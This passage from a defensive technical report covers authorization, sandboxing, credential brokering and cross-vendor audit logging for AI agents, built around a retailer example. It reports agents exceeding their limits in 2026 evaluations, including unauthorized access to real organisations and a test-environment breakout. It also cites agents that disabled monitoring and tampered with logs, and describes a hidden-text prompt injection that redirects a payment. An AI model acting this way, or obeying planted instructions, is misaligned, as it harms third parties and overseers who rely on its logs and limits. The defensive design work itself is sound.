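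The retailer has now spent 7,500 dollars from a budget of 5,000. Waiting longer at step 4 would make this less likely but could not rule it out, because a slow payment and a failed one look the same from outside. A payment identifier would stop vendor D from paying for the shelves twice, but it would not block the second brackets order, because that is a different request.

Zhu and Wang propose keeping the money reserved until vendor D confirms the payment or proves that it can no longer happen. If vendor D can do neither, the platform permanently writes off that part of the budget. The retailer may still have the money, but its agents can no longer spend it under this grant.

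### Withdrawing permission in the middle of a chain

Suppose the retailer finds a problem with the purchasing agent at 14:05 and cancels its token. The shelving sub-agent has a separate token, valid until 14:30. Jones and colleagues describe token exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Cancelling the old token therefore does not generally cancel the new one, and the sub-agent could keep making payments until 14:30. Disabling the purchasing agent's account would not necessarily help, since the sub-agent has its own identity.

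Short lifetimes limit the damage only if each new token expires no later than its parent. But the transaction tokens draft lets a token outlast its parent if the issuer's policy allows it.

Madhira's stricter proposal requires that cancelling one credential invalidate every credential derived from it, and that the service check for cancellations each time it makes a decision. Vendor D would have to check the manager's, purchasing agent's and sub-agent's grants before each payment. This cuts off access fastest, but it makes each payment depend on several sources of information being online.

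Vendor D can invalidate every copy derived from a macaroon by cancelling the original serial number. This would also stop the brackets sub-agent, even if only the shelving sub-agent had gone wrong. Vendor D can stop a single branch only if each branch has its own identifier in the credential.

*AOS* offers a sensible compromise in which each grant specifies the longest acceptable delay before a withdrawal takes effect. The retailer might accept an hour's delay for reading product brochures and a few seconds for payments. Agents with high-risk permissions would get short-lived grants, which services would check online.

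Withdrawing a grant also cannot reverse what has already happened. Zhu and Wang give each grant a generation number so that vendor D can refuse new requests from an older generation, but a payment that vendor D accepted before the change may still go through.

### When two paths lead to the same agent

The two sub-agents might both use one delivery agent, which books a lorry for the shelves and brackets. If the retailer then withdraws the shelving sub-agent's permission, the delivery agent should still be able to deliver the brackets. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that handles this by keeping access to a shared agent while at least one independent path to it remains valid. Both paths here depend on the purchasing agent, so both fail if the retailer withdraws that agent's permission.

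Merging budgets needs more care because the same money could be counted twice. Suppose each sub-agent tells the delivery agent that it may spend 300 dollars. The delivery agent has 600 dollars if these are separate sums, but only 300 if both refer to the same money that the purchasing agent set aside. Adding them in the second case would create a budget that nobody approved. Zhu and Wang therefore allow a merger only when the two sums do not overlap and come from the same original grant. The merger must also use up both sums in one step, so that no one can spend them again separately.

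The delivery agent may spend the merged money only for purposes that both grants allow. If one grant permits payments to carriers X and Y and the other permits payments to Y and Z, the agent may pay only Y. Madhira applies a similar rule to credentials from different issuers. If one credential allows payments of up to 10,000 dollars and another allows payments to a certain supplier, an agent with both must not assume that it can pay that supplier 10,000 dollars.

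Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful when combined. One path might let the delivery agent read contracts, and the other might let it send messages outside the company. Muruaga's system keeps a list of forbidden combinations and checks each action against all earlier actions in the session. If someone has listed this combination, the system can block the message after the agent has read a contract.

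### Carrying permission into another company

Transaction tokens are valid only within one trust domain. *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Fletcher, Kasselman and O'Dell, 2026) proposes a way to exchange one for an access token in another domain. In its example, a company's mail service needs an outside firm to rate a message for spam. The mail service sends its transaction token to the company's authorization server, which removes details the outside firm should not see and issues a signed grant. The outside firm's authorization server exchanges that grant for an access token. Unlike the ID-JAG method for MCP, this does not need an identity provider that both companies trust, and it works for automated jobs with no user present.

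Madhira recommends that companies avoid passing permission to one another. Each would authorize its own agents, and the agents would call each other as services. A signed chain can show where permission came from, but not which company controlled the agent that used it or what safeguards that company had. A break-in at one company could also expose permissions that another granted.

This works well for vendor C, because the purchasing agent can ask vendor C's pricing agent for a quote without giving it any of the retailer's permissions. It works less well if vendor C's agent has to read the retailer's contract at vendor B to calculate a discount. The retailer could then give vendor C's agent its own narrow permission to read that contract, which at least keeps the chain to one step.

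Madhira proposes a portable authorization standard for permissions that other companies have to understand. Each credential names the agent, the issuer, the permitted actions and the conditions. The conditions come in four basic types: numerical limits, time windows, lists of allowed or forbidden values, and text patterns such as the beginning of a file name. The receiving company may add stricter rules, and it refuses any request with a condition it does not recognise.

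In Madhira's insurance example, an insurer's agent negotiates with a repair shop. The agent's credential permits settlements between 500 and 5,000 dollars for certain car claims on a single day, so the repair shop's software would accept a settlement of 3,200 dollars and refuse one of 7,500. In the aerospace example, an agent follows a part from supplier to supplier and collects evidence of its origin and test results, while each supplier keeps its manufacturing methods private.

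The core of this standard would not prevent the 10,000-dollar purchase, because its numerical limits apply to one action at a time. Madhira adds cumulative limits as an optional extension, planned for the last of five adoption phases. The credential would contain the signed address of a shared counter, and the receiving company would refuse the payment if it could not reach the counter. In another version, the agent instead carries a signed record of its remaining balance, but two sub-agents could show copies of that record to two payment companies at the same time. A standard for agents that spend money should require some form of cumulative limit.

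### How well researchers have tested the proposals

| Proposal | Narrows each step? | Caps total spending? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Not required | No | Published internet standard |
| Transaction tokens | May not widen scope | No | IETF working-group draft |
| Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* | Yes | Tracks budgets along each chain | Working code and simulated attacks |
| Zhu and Wang's protocol | Yes | Yes | Proofs and small crash tests |
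| Madhira's portable standard | Yes | Optional extension | None beyond worked examples |

Muruaga has the most test results. The tests inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, so the outcome did not depend on whether a model resisted. In AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero. A separate check of each action against the declared task cut successful manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. Completion of ordinary tasks also fell, by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two settings. But these results mostly concern forbidden combinations and declared tasks. The evidence on delegation itself is a set of 99 scenarios with chains two to eight steps deep. Muruaga also assumes that attackers cannot compromise the identity provider, policy engine or audit store, an assumption that is easier to defend inside one company than across five.

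Zhu and Wang used automated tools to explore the possible sequences of events in small versions of their protocol. They also ran two processes that shared a database and crashed them at awkward moments. Total spending stayed within the budget, and the tests caught deliberately faulty versions, including one that returned money after a timeout. The guarantee depends on every payment passing through a gateway that enforces the maximum charge and never signs contradictory receipts. They did not test the protocol in production.

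Madhira's standard has not been implemented. The insurance and aerospace cases are scenarios Madhira reasoned through, and no insurer or manufacturer ran any software. Madhira lists a reference implementation, speed measurements and conformance tests as future work. Fletcher and colleagues' profile is also at an early stage. It is an individual draft that the OAuth group had not adopted by July 2026.

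### What two companies must agree on first

Fletcher and colleagues require the companies to agree, before any token passes between them, on how their names for people and agents correspond, which details may be shared, and which policy applies. They don't specify how companies should reach this agreement. When permissions involve money, the companies also need to agree on who keeps the running total and how quickly a withdrawal of permission must take effect.

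The hardest part is establishing what a permission means. A $5,000 limit could apply to each order, each day or the whole job. Madhira proposes a shared vocabulary with fixed terms for amount, currency, recipient, total budget and so on. Each company would publish a table matching its own field names to those terms. The software would refuse a request if an entry was missing, out of date or of the wrong type, such as text where the rule needs a number.

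These checks would not catch every misunderstanding. Suppose the retailer's $5,000 limit includes tax, but vendor D has matched "amount" to the price before tax. An order for $4,900 would pass, and with 10% tax the retailer would pay $5,390. The checks would miss the error because both fields contain numbers and both signatures are valid. The companies could find such differences by running the same sample orders through both systems before connecting them, including an order that exceeds the limit only after tax.

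## How should agents be kept apart from other workloads and from each other?

Agents often write and run small programs as they work. The retailer's purchasing agent, for example, might write one to compare two price lists. If text in a contract led it to run an attacker's program instead, that program could use everything the agent can access, perhaps including stored tokens or another customer's data. Workload separation limits that access. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) designs each layer of protection on the assumption that an attacker already controls the agent completely. That assumption is a good starting point for a common standard because it doesn't depend on how well any particular model resists attack.

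### From a restricted process to a separate machine

Every program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and use the network. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the machine's kernel the agent's code can reach.

A process sandbox runs code on the ordinary system but has the kernel refuse certain requests. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) is one built for agents on developers' own computers. It can confine a command to one folder, hide the user's login keys and limit where the command connects, all without administrator rights. But the code still interacts directly with the real kernel, and Sandlock is not meant to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws.

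A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but all the containers on a machine normally share one kernel, so a program in one container can disrupt the others even without an attacker. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One agent searched all the files it could see, triggered a kernel bug and crashed the kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own kernels, so a crash like this need not bring down the whole server.

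A user-space kernel is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's requests itself. The best known is gVisor. According to the documentation of Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents on the container system Kubernetes, an attacker who escapes a container protected by gVisor reaches only gVisor's kernel. But gVisor can also have flaws, and it does not support every request that Linux programs make.

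A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own stripped-down kernel, so to escape, an attacker has to break the software that runs the virtual machine. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud and the agent sandboxes sold by E2B and Vercel all use Firecracker, a program for running microVMs.

| Type of sandbox | What it blocks | What can still get through | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
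| Process sandbox (Sandlock) | Access to unlisted files and hosts | Attacks on the shared kernel | About 6 ms |
| Container (Docker) | Access to other containers' files and processes | Attacks on the shared kernel | About 300 ms |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Most direct contact with the machine's kernel | Attacks on gVisor itself | About 200 ms |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Direct contact with the machine's kernel | Attacks on the software that runs the virtual machine | About 100 ms |

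The start times in the table are rough and come from Wang and Zheng, who built the fastest system listed. The table shows microVMs starting faster than containers, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite, so start times probably depend heavily on the surrounding software.

Reduced capacity is a more serious drawback for a platform like vendor A's. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server, which suggests that the microVM's stronger boundary could cut capacity by about three quarters. The effect on a single task is small. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and 20–40% overhead to sequential file reads. Each call to the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would hardly notice the difference. Start-up time matters more for a coding agent that runs dozens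 of short commands a minute, but the agent could run them all in one microVM.

With all four types, vendor A can still look inside because it owns the machine. Confidential virtual machines use processor features to hide their memory even from the machine's operating system. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in one of these and its supervisor in another. The supervisor holds the rules, credentials and log, so an attacker who takes over the agent's whole virtual machine still cannot change them. The retailer could also use attestation to check which supervisor vendor A had started.

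File performance and delays on short messages worsened by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more. These figures come from a development board that only approximates the intended hardware. The design also needs changes to the chip's trusted firmware, and it does not protect the agent's tools and sub-agents from each other because it puts them in the same virtual machine.

### Limiting where an agent can connect

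Even in the strongest sandbox, code with an open internet connection can send out everything it can read. Podala Narasimha therefore begins with a default-deny network, which blocks every connection except those on an approved list. The purchasing agent needs to reach the model and vendors B, C and D, while the program that compares price lists needs no connection.

The list should use host names, because outside services often change their IP addresses. Kubernetes' standard network rules only handle IP addresses, so vendor A would need an add-on to filter by host name. Vendor A could also change the list during a task, as DeepSeek's platform does. That platform can let a sandbox download Python packages while blocking JavaScript ones.

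An allowlist restricts where an agent can send data but not what it sends. Wang and Zheng warn that an approved address may also lead to services an attacker controls. A proxy can check the exact web address of each request, but for encrypted traffic this requires decryption, which gives the proxy access to everything the agent sends. An approved service may also pass data on. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of a service that fetches software for a caller.

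Ghosh's system, an early open-source product from a small company, runs each job in a microVM with no network card. All traffic goes through a proxy outside the microVM, and the agent cannot look up host names itself, which closes another route for leaking data. If the agent requests a host that isn't on the approved list, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. ASD's ACSC also recommends human approval for outgoing connections where an error would have serious consequences. An agent that often needs new hosts would soon produce the same tiresome prompts as other approval systems, so it would be better to refuse unlisted hosts and have an administrator review the list.

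### Separating customers, sub-agents and memories

Vendor A runs agents for many retailers and should give each retailer its own sandbox. Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for every session, because a sandbox that serves several users can carry data or planted text from one user to the next. DeepSeek reuses containers for short tasks and clears them with what Huang and colleagues call "best-effort cleanup". That may be acceptable when every task belongs to DeepSeek, but at Vendor A, a file left over from one retailer's purchase could reach a competitor.

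Separate sandboxes would not have prevented the thefts at Drift or Mittwald, where the vendor's own service held the exposed tokens. Vendor A therefore also has to separate customers in its databases, backups and token stores, for example by encrypting each customer's tokens with a different key. Separate keys make administration harder, and they only help if they are not all kept in one place.

Agents that work for the same customer also need boundaries between them. ASD's ACSC describes a customer-support agent that uses a third-party scheduling component. An attacker who compromises the component reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds because the agents are not properly separated. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) shows a stricter arrangement, in which three agents each have their own gVisor sandbox and capabilities, and communicate through a shared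 chat server. The sandboxes keep the agents' files and processes apart, but an injected instruction could still travel through the chat, so each agent should treat messages from the others as untrusted text.

Memory can carry an attack from one task to another in the same way. If the purchasing agent saves a note that the supplier has changed banks, it may act on the note next month, even if somebody has since removed the white text from the contract. Vendor A could keep a separate memory for each customer and type of task, record where each note came from, and never use remembered text as a source of bank details. The agent would then lose some useful information, such as a warehouse worker's remark that the loading bay is closed on Fridays.

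### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

An agent can use a credential without being able to read it. A credential broker is a program outside the sandbox that adds the real credential to approved requests. With Ghosh's method, the shelving payment would work like this:

1. The retailer gives the broker its token for vendor D and specifies that the token may go only to vendor D's payment address, in one particular field of the request.
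2. The sandbox receives a meaningless placeholder instead of the token.
3. The purchasing agent sends a payment request containing the placeholder.
4. The broker checks the destination and replaces the placeholder with the token.
5. If vendor D's reply happens to contain the token, the broker removes it before the agent sees the reply.

An attacker who copied everything in the sandbox would get only the placeholder. The broker could also hold the private key for DPoP, so malicious code in the sandbox could not sign its own requests.

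Ghosh knows of no other agent sandbox that keeps credentials out of an agent's reach while letting the agent use them. But Abdollahi and colleagues describe a similar design in OpenShell, Nvidia's system for running agents, where a supervisor outside the sandbox adds credentials to requests. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) recommends adding only short-lived credentials, and only after a policy check.

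The policy check matters because a broker prevents theft of a token but not its misuse. In the white-text attack, the broker would receive a request to vendor D's real address and attach the real token. The broker is also a valuable target, as Drift's token store was, so vendor A should run a separate broker for each customer, or at least keep customers' tokens apart inside a shared one.

### Separating what an agent reads from what it does

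Serious harm usually requires a single session to combine exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and the ability to send information out or change something. Podala Narasimha lists these three conditions, drawing on the developer Simon Willison and on Meta's "Agents Rule of Two". Removing any one condition greatly limits what a prompt injection can do.

The purchasing agent has all three, since it reads a contract that others can edit, holds confidential prices and can pay. Vendor A could divide its work among separate stages:

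1. A planner sees the manager's request but not the contract. It fixes the steps: read the contract, get a quote, place the order.
2. A reader sees the contract but has no tools. It fills in a form with the product code, price and delivery date.
3. Ordinary software checks the form. The product code must exist in the catalogue, the price must be a number below the limit, and there is no field for comments.
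4. A buyer places the order from the checked form, and takes the supplier's account number from the retailer's own records.

The white text reaches only the second stage, where it cannot add a step or change the payee. Wang and Zheng's sandbox supports this arrangement by restricting each stage differently. The stage that reads untrusted text has no network connection, and the stage with a connection never receives the text. If the reading stage uses a rented model, software outside its sandbox has to pass the contract to the model. ASD's ACSC recommends a similar division into roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator".

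An injection can still put false information in the form. The white text could make the reader report a price of 4,900 dollars for shelves that cost 3,400, and the software would accept it. Comparing the price with vendor C's quote might catch this. The form also leaves out anything its designer did not expect, such as a discount for orders placed before Friday. Adding a comments field would solve that problem but let instructions through to the next stage, so a person should handle unusual clauses.

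### How much of this has anyone measured?

There is little evidence that these layers stop prompt injection. Podala Narasimha reports no attack rates. Wang and Zheng's main results and most of Abdollahi and colleagues' results concern speed. Ghosh checked that the sandbox's barriers worked as intended, but did not test how often a model followed planted instructions.

The best available figures still come from Kodathala's and Muruaga's tests of permission controls. Muruaga's method, which inserts the attacker's action directly instead of waiting for planted text to mislead a model, would also suit the staged purchase. Testers would put hostile values in the reader's form and count how many led to a wrong payment and how many legitimate purchases failed.

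### Agents that went beyond their limits in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three testing bodies reported that agents had affected real systems during tests of the agents' hacking skills. The tests used unusually permissive settings, with some normal safeguards switched off, so the results cannot show how often commercial agents do this.

OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets.

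The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a test in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. The agents did not break out of their sandbox. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against real people. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

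Bhushan calls OpenAI's case a containment failure and AISI's an authority failure, in which the agent could do more than anyone intended. A stronger sandbox might have prevented OpenAI's failure but would not have prevented AISI's, because the internet connection was part of the design. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access, instead of allowing it by default, and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

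The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News, describes an AI assistant that booked classes at an Australian gym further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. A sandbox would not have prevented this authority failure, because the assistant needed access to the booking system to do its job, so the booking system should have refused the changes.

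Anthropic's case is the most relevant to a chain of vendors. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Both companies were relying on a boundary that did not exist, so nobody had to break one. Neither company noticed until the review, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed either.

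### Who is responsible for each boundary

The same misunderstanding could easily arise between the retailer and vendor A. ASD's ACSC addresses its advice on isolation to "vendors and operators" together, which is sensible for general guidance but does not settle which of them must block the network. A standard should give each boundary to one party, normally the one whose software can enforce it:

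| Boundary | Who enforces it | What the retailer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Between the retailer's agent and other customers' agents | Vendor A | The type of sandbox, and whether customers share it |
| Between the agent and the internet | Vendor A, using a list the retailer approves | Every permitted destination |
| Between the agent and its credentials | Vendor A | Where the broker runs and who can read its store |
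| Between the retailer's contracts and other customers' files | Vendor B | How vendor B separates files, search indexes and backups |
| Between the retailer's requests and vendor C's other customers | Vendor C | What its agent remembers after giving a quote |
| Between an approved payment and any other payment | Vendor D | Which details it checks before it pays |
| Between different customers' requests to the model | The AI developer | What it stores and for how long |

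The retailer still has to decide what the agent is for. Vendor A can block every destination not on the list, but it cannot know that the retailer stopped buying from vendor C last month.

### What a standard could demand

The first requirement would be a written statement of the boundary, in a form that software can read. Vendor A's might look like this:

```
agent: retailer-17/purchasing-agent
sandbox: microVM, new for each task
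network: deny all except vendor-b, vendor-c, vendor-d, model
credentials: held by broker outside the sandbox
memory: this retailer only, no bank details
log: written by broker, agent has no write access
last_test: 2026-12-01, passed
```

With a statement like this, Anthropic and Irregular could have compared what each expected, and a line that read "network: open" would have stood out.

The second requirement would be a default-deny network that blocks every kind of connection, including name lookups, unless it is on an approved list. Each addition to the list should include the name of the person who approved it. Vendors concerned that this would slow down agents doing open-ended research could run those agents in a separate sandbox with broad internet access but no confidential data and no ability to make payments.

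The third would be to deny agents write access to their own logs. Abdollahi and colleagues cite audits that found some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. The supervisor or broker should record each request as it passes through, so that the log does not depend on the agent's account of what it did. This log will miss anything that happens entirely inside the sandbox.

The last requirement would be a test of the other three. A harmless program inside the sandbox would try to contact an unlisted host, open another customer's files, read the broker's tokens and change the log, and every attempt should fail. Ghosh's automated test runs 13 similar checks in 28.5 seconds, including downloading and starting the system, so vendor A could repeat such a test after every software update. Anthropic concluded that checking all routes to the internet before its tests would have helped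 reveal the problem sooner.

Vendor A's own test results would not be very convincing to vendor D. A standard could include the test program and let customers run it as an ordinary task on vendor A's platform. The test would find a connection left open, but probably not an unknown flaw in the sandbox.

Vendor C might refuse to describe or test its boundaries, perhaps because its pricing agent is a trade secret. The retailer could still use the agent, but should assume that anything the retailer sends may reach vendor C's other customers. A quote for shelving needs only a product code, a quantity and a delivery area, so the retailer can keep the contract, the budget and the name of its current supplier out of the request.

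## What must audit logs record for an action to be traced across vendors?

Suppose the retailer's accountant finds that vendor D has paid 5,000 dollars for shelving to a bank account that nobody at the retailer recognises. The manager asked for shelving, the model chose the payee, the agent sent the payment, and somebody may have planted the account number in a document. Each vendor has some of the evidence of who caused the payment, but an investigator can use it only if the vendors' records can be linked.

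### What each vendor has to write down

Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, wants evidence of who an agent was, what permissions it had at the time, why a particular action was allowed, and what the agent had read beforehand. Vendor D's entry for the payment could cover most of that:

| Field | Vendor D's entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
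| User | Purchasing manager | Whose permission did the agent use? |
| Agent | retailer-17/purchasing-agent, configuration 14 | Which configured agent asked? |
| Instance | Process 81 at vendor A | Which running copy of it? |
| Delegation chain | Manager → purchasing agent | Who passed the permission on? |
| Tool and version | create_payment 3.2 | Which code ran? |
| Arguments | $5,000 to account 9930-1185, order SH-2071 | What exactly did the agent request? |
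| Policy decision | Allowed by rule 7, policy version 22 | Why did vendor D accept it? |
| Result | Paid, reference 55120 | What happened? |
| Time | 4 December, 10:02:15 UTC | When? |
| Trace identifier | 0af7…319c | Which other records belong to this purchase? |

Vendor A has to add the model version that the AI developer reported and a list of everything in the model's input, with the source of each item and when the agent retrieved it. Vendor D cannot see either of these.

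The version numbers are easy to leave out, but investigators need them. If vendor D rewrote rule 7 last week, an entry that names only the rule is misleading because it doesn't show which version applied. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a commercial system that never edits the definition of an action. It adds a new version instead, and each log entry points to the version then in force. They also note that changing a tool's description can change what an agent does without any change to code, so the tool's version number should cover its description too.

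The log should also record refused requests. If vendor D rejected two payments before it accepted this one, the investigator will want to know what the agent changed on the third attempt.

### The joined record

The retailer can use those fields to put the vendors' entries in order. In this table, each step has a short label, and "parent" means the step that led to it.

| Time (UTC) | Recorded by | Step | Parent | Entry |
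|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Dec, 16:20:11 | Vendor B | – | – | Guest account "supplier-4" saves version 12 of the contract |
| 4 Dec, 10:02:07 | Vendor A | s1 | – | Manager asks for shelving for store 12 |
| 10:02:09 | Vendor A | s2 | s1 | Agent calls read_file |
| 10:02:09 | Vendor B | s3 | s2 | Returns version 12; allowed under contracts:read |
| 10:02:11 | Vendor A | s4 | s1 | Agent calls get_quote |
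| 10:02:12 | Vendor C | s5 | s4 | Quotes $3,400 |
| 10:02:14 | Vendor A | s6 | s1 | Model proposes a payment; its input held the manager's request, contract version 12 and the quote |
| 10:02:15 | Vendor A | s7 | s6 | Agent calls create_payment |
| 10:02:15 | Vendor D | s8 | s7 | Pays $5,000 to account 9930-1185; allowed by rule 7 |

The investigator starts at the bottom of the record and works back. Step s6 lists three inputs, and only one of them, version 12 of the contract, contains the account number. Version 11 doesn't contain it, so the edit by "supplier-4" is very probably the cause. The investigator next needs to find out who was using that guest account. The record also shows two missed chances to stop the payment. Rule 7 checked the amount but not the payee, and nobody compared the 5,000 dollars with a quote of 3,400.

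The first row has no step label because the edit happened a day earlier, before the purchase began. A trace identifier would have led the investigator only as far as the contract. The version number connects the payment to the person who changed the document, which is why the list of inputs matters.

### How a trace identifier travels

Programmers already follow requests through large systems this way. A trace is the record of everything that one request set off, and a span is one timed operation within it, such as reading a file. The web standard for passing this information on, W3C Trace Context, puts it into a short text called `traceparent`:

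```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The opening 00 is the format's version. The long number identifies the trace, the shorter one identifies the calling span, and the final 01 means that the caller is recording this trace. For the shelving purchase it works like this:

1. When the manager asks for shelving, vendor A's platform picks a random trace identifier.
2. It gives each operation its own span identifier. When the agent calls vendor B, the platform sends the trace identifier and the span identifier of that call.
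3. Vendor B creates a new span for its own work, and records vendor A's span as the parent.
4. If vendor B has to call a storage company, it passes on the same trace identifier with its own span identifier.
5. Vendor D does the same when the payment arrives.

The parent links put the steps in order even if the vendors' clocks disagree by a few seconds.

A `traceparent` does not prove who sent it. Vendor C could copy the retailer's trace identifier onto an unrelated request, or a badly written program could keep reusing an old one. DPoP would not help, because MCP carries the trace identifier in the request body, which DPoP's proof does not cover. Vendor D should therefore record the incoming identifier as an unverified claim, along with the caller's authenticated identity and a reference number that Vendor D generates itself.

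Monitoring systems also commonly keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough to find slow servers, but an investigator may need a trace that was discarded, such as the one recording a payment, so audit entries have to be exempt from sampling.

### What MCP changed in July 2026

Until this year, the agent and the tool server tended to produce separate traces, with nothing to connect them. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists a fix among the minor changes in July's revision. A request can carry `traceparent` and two related fields in `_meta`, the part of an MCP message reserved for metadata. Several developer kits already did this. The revision standardized the field names so that a trace can follow a tool call from the host through the tool server to whatever the server calls next.

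These names are an exception to MCP's usual rule that such fields begin with a domain name. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change, a developer who followed the usual rule and wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` would break the trace. Support still depends on the software version. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, had to patch the private internals of version 1 of the Python MCP package to read trace information on the server side, while version 2 passes it on natively. The revision documents a convention but does not require tool servers to store the trace information they receive.

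Other July changes affect logs less obviously:

- **Sessions are gone.** A tool server used to give each connection a session identifier, which many logs probably used to group requests. Each request now stands alone. A server that needs continuity can issue its own reference, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. That reference is then visible in any log that records arguments.
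- **Software names itself on every request.** Clients should send their name and version each time, and servers should do the same in their results. This helps an investigator sort entries, but nothing authenticates the name.
- **One action can produce several requests.** If vendor D wants the manager to confirm a payment, it returns a question and the client repeats the call with the answer. If a connection breaks, the client has to send the request again under a new number. A log that counts requests could show two payments where there was one, so each entry needs a payment reference that stays the same.
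- **MCP's own logging feature is on its way out.** It let a tool server send log messages to the client. Model Context Protocol promises that it will work for at least another twelve months, and Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest removal date. The recommended replacement for remote servers is OpenTelemetry.

MCP's old logging feature was a weak audit log because the server chose what to send and the client could ignore it. Dropping it is reasonable, but that leaves MCP with no audit log of its own, only a way to connect logs that vendors keep by other means.

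### Shared names for the fields

Even with a common trace identifier, the retailer would struggle to match the records if vendor A wrote "agent_name" where vendor B wrote "caller". OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting traces and other operating data, publishes agreed names for such fields. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that answered. The last two can differ because a developer may route a request for a general model name to a dated version.

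*How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), by the database company Greptime, shows that the span for an agent's run contains the spans for its model and tool calls, and that the tool server's span sits inside the client's. The conventions do not record prompts and answers by default. A company that turns on this recording can store the text in the trace, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the trace. Storing it elsewhere is better for audit because the company can restrict who reads the text and decide separately how long to keep it.

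These conventions are useful but unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. They still had "Development" status, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports no official release there as of 21 August. Greptime found changes to the AI fields in every main release from 1.37 to 1.41. The version it described in May had a field for MCP's session identifier, but MCP removed that identifier two months later. A common standard could name one dated version and update it on a schedule, though vendors would then have to support old field names for longer than they might like.

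The agent conventions were also built for finding faults and controlling costs. They have detailed fields for counting tokens (the pieces of text that models process and developers charge for), but no standard fields for the delegation chain or the policy decision. The recording software fills in the AI provider field with its best guess, which may not be the company that runs the model.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a security standard, gives events from different products one format so that a security team can search them together. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a profile for AI operations, with objects for the model and the messages. The profile adds fields to ordinary event types, such as calls to another program or queries to a database (lmodel's copy of the next version lists these two and a third, for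 processes). *AOS tracing with OCSF*, from the software security organisation OWASP, shows an agent's use of a tool as OCSF's standard "API Activity" event. The retailer's security software can then treat a payment by an agent much like any other API call.

AWS led the founding of OCSF, so its support is expected, but the framework also has contributors from 200 organisations. Member states of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations body, backed it in December 2025, with formal ratification planned for June 2026.

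A standard would probably need both OpenTelemetry and OCSF. OpenTelemetry connects s7 at vendor A to s8 at vendor D, while OCSF makes s8 readable to a security team that has never used vendor D's product. Their maintainers have started to work together. *AI Security Events* (2025), an individual proposal in the IETF's format, would add five kinds of event to formats such as OCSF. Its "semantic data lineage" events come closest to supplying the missing link in the shelving case, because they would track information as an AI system transforms it.

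### Detecting changes with a hash chain

The investigator also needs to know that nobody has altered the entries. Suppose an employee at vendor D helped the thief and wants to change the payee in the log. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, and the simplest kind is a hash chain. With *eᵢ* for entry number *i*, H for a hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data together, the hash of each entry is:

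```
hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)
```

The first entry has no earlier hash to build on, so h₀ is a fixed starting value. Because h₅₀₁ depends on h₅₀₀, which depends on h₄₉₉, each hash covers the whole log up to that point. If the employee changes the payee in entry 500, h₅₀₀ no longer matches the entry. Correcting h₅₀₀ makes h₅₀₁ wrong, so the employee would have to recompute every later hash as well.

That only helps if the employee cannot also recalculate every later hash. Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can do this, and for a million entries it takes a computer seconds.

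Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. Suppose the log has 1,000 entries and the employee deletes the last three. A program that checks the chain still finds every link correct, because the first 997 entries and their hashes don't depend on the deleted ones.

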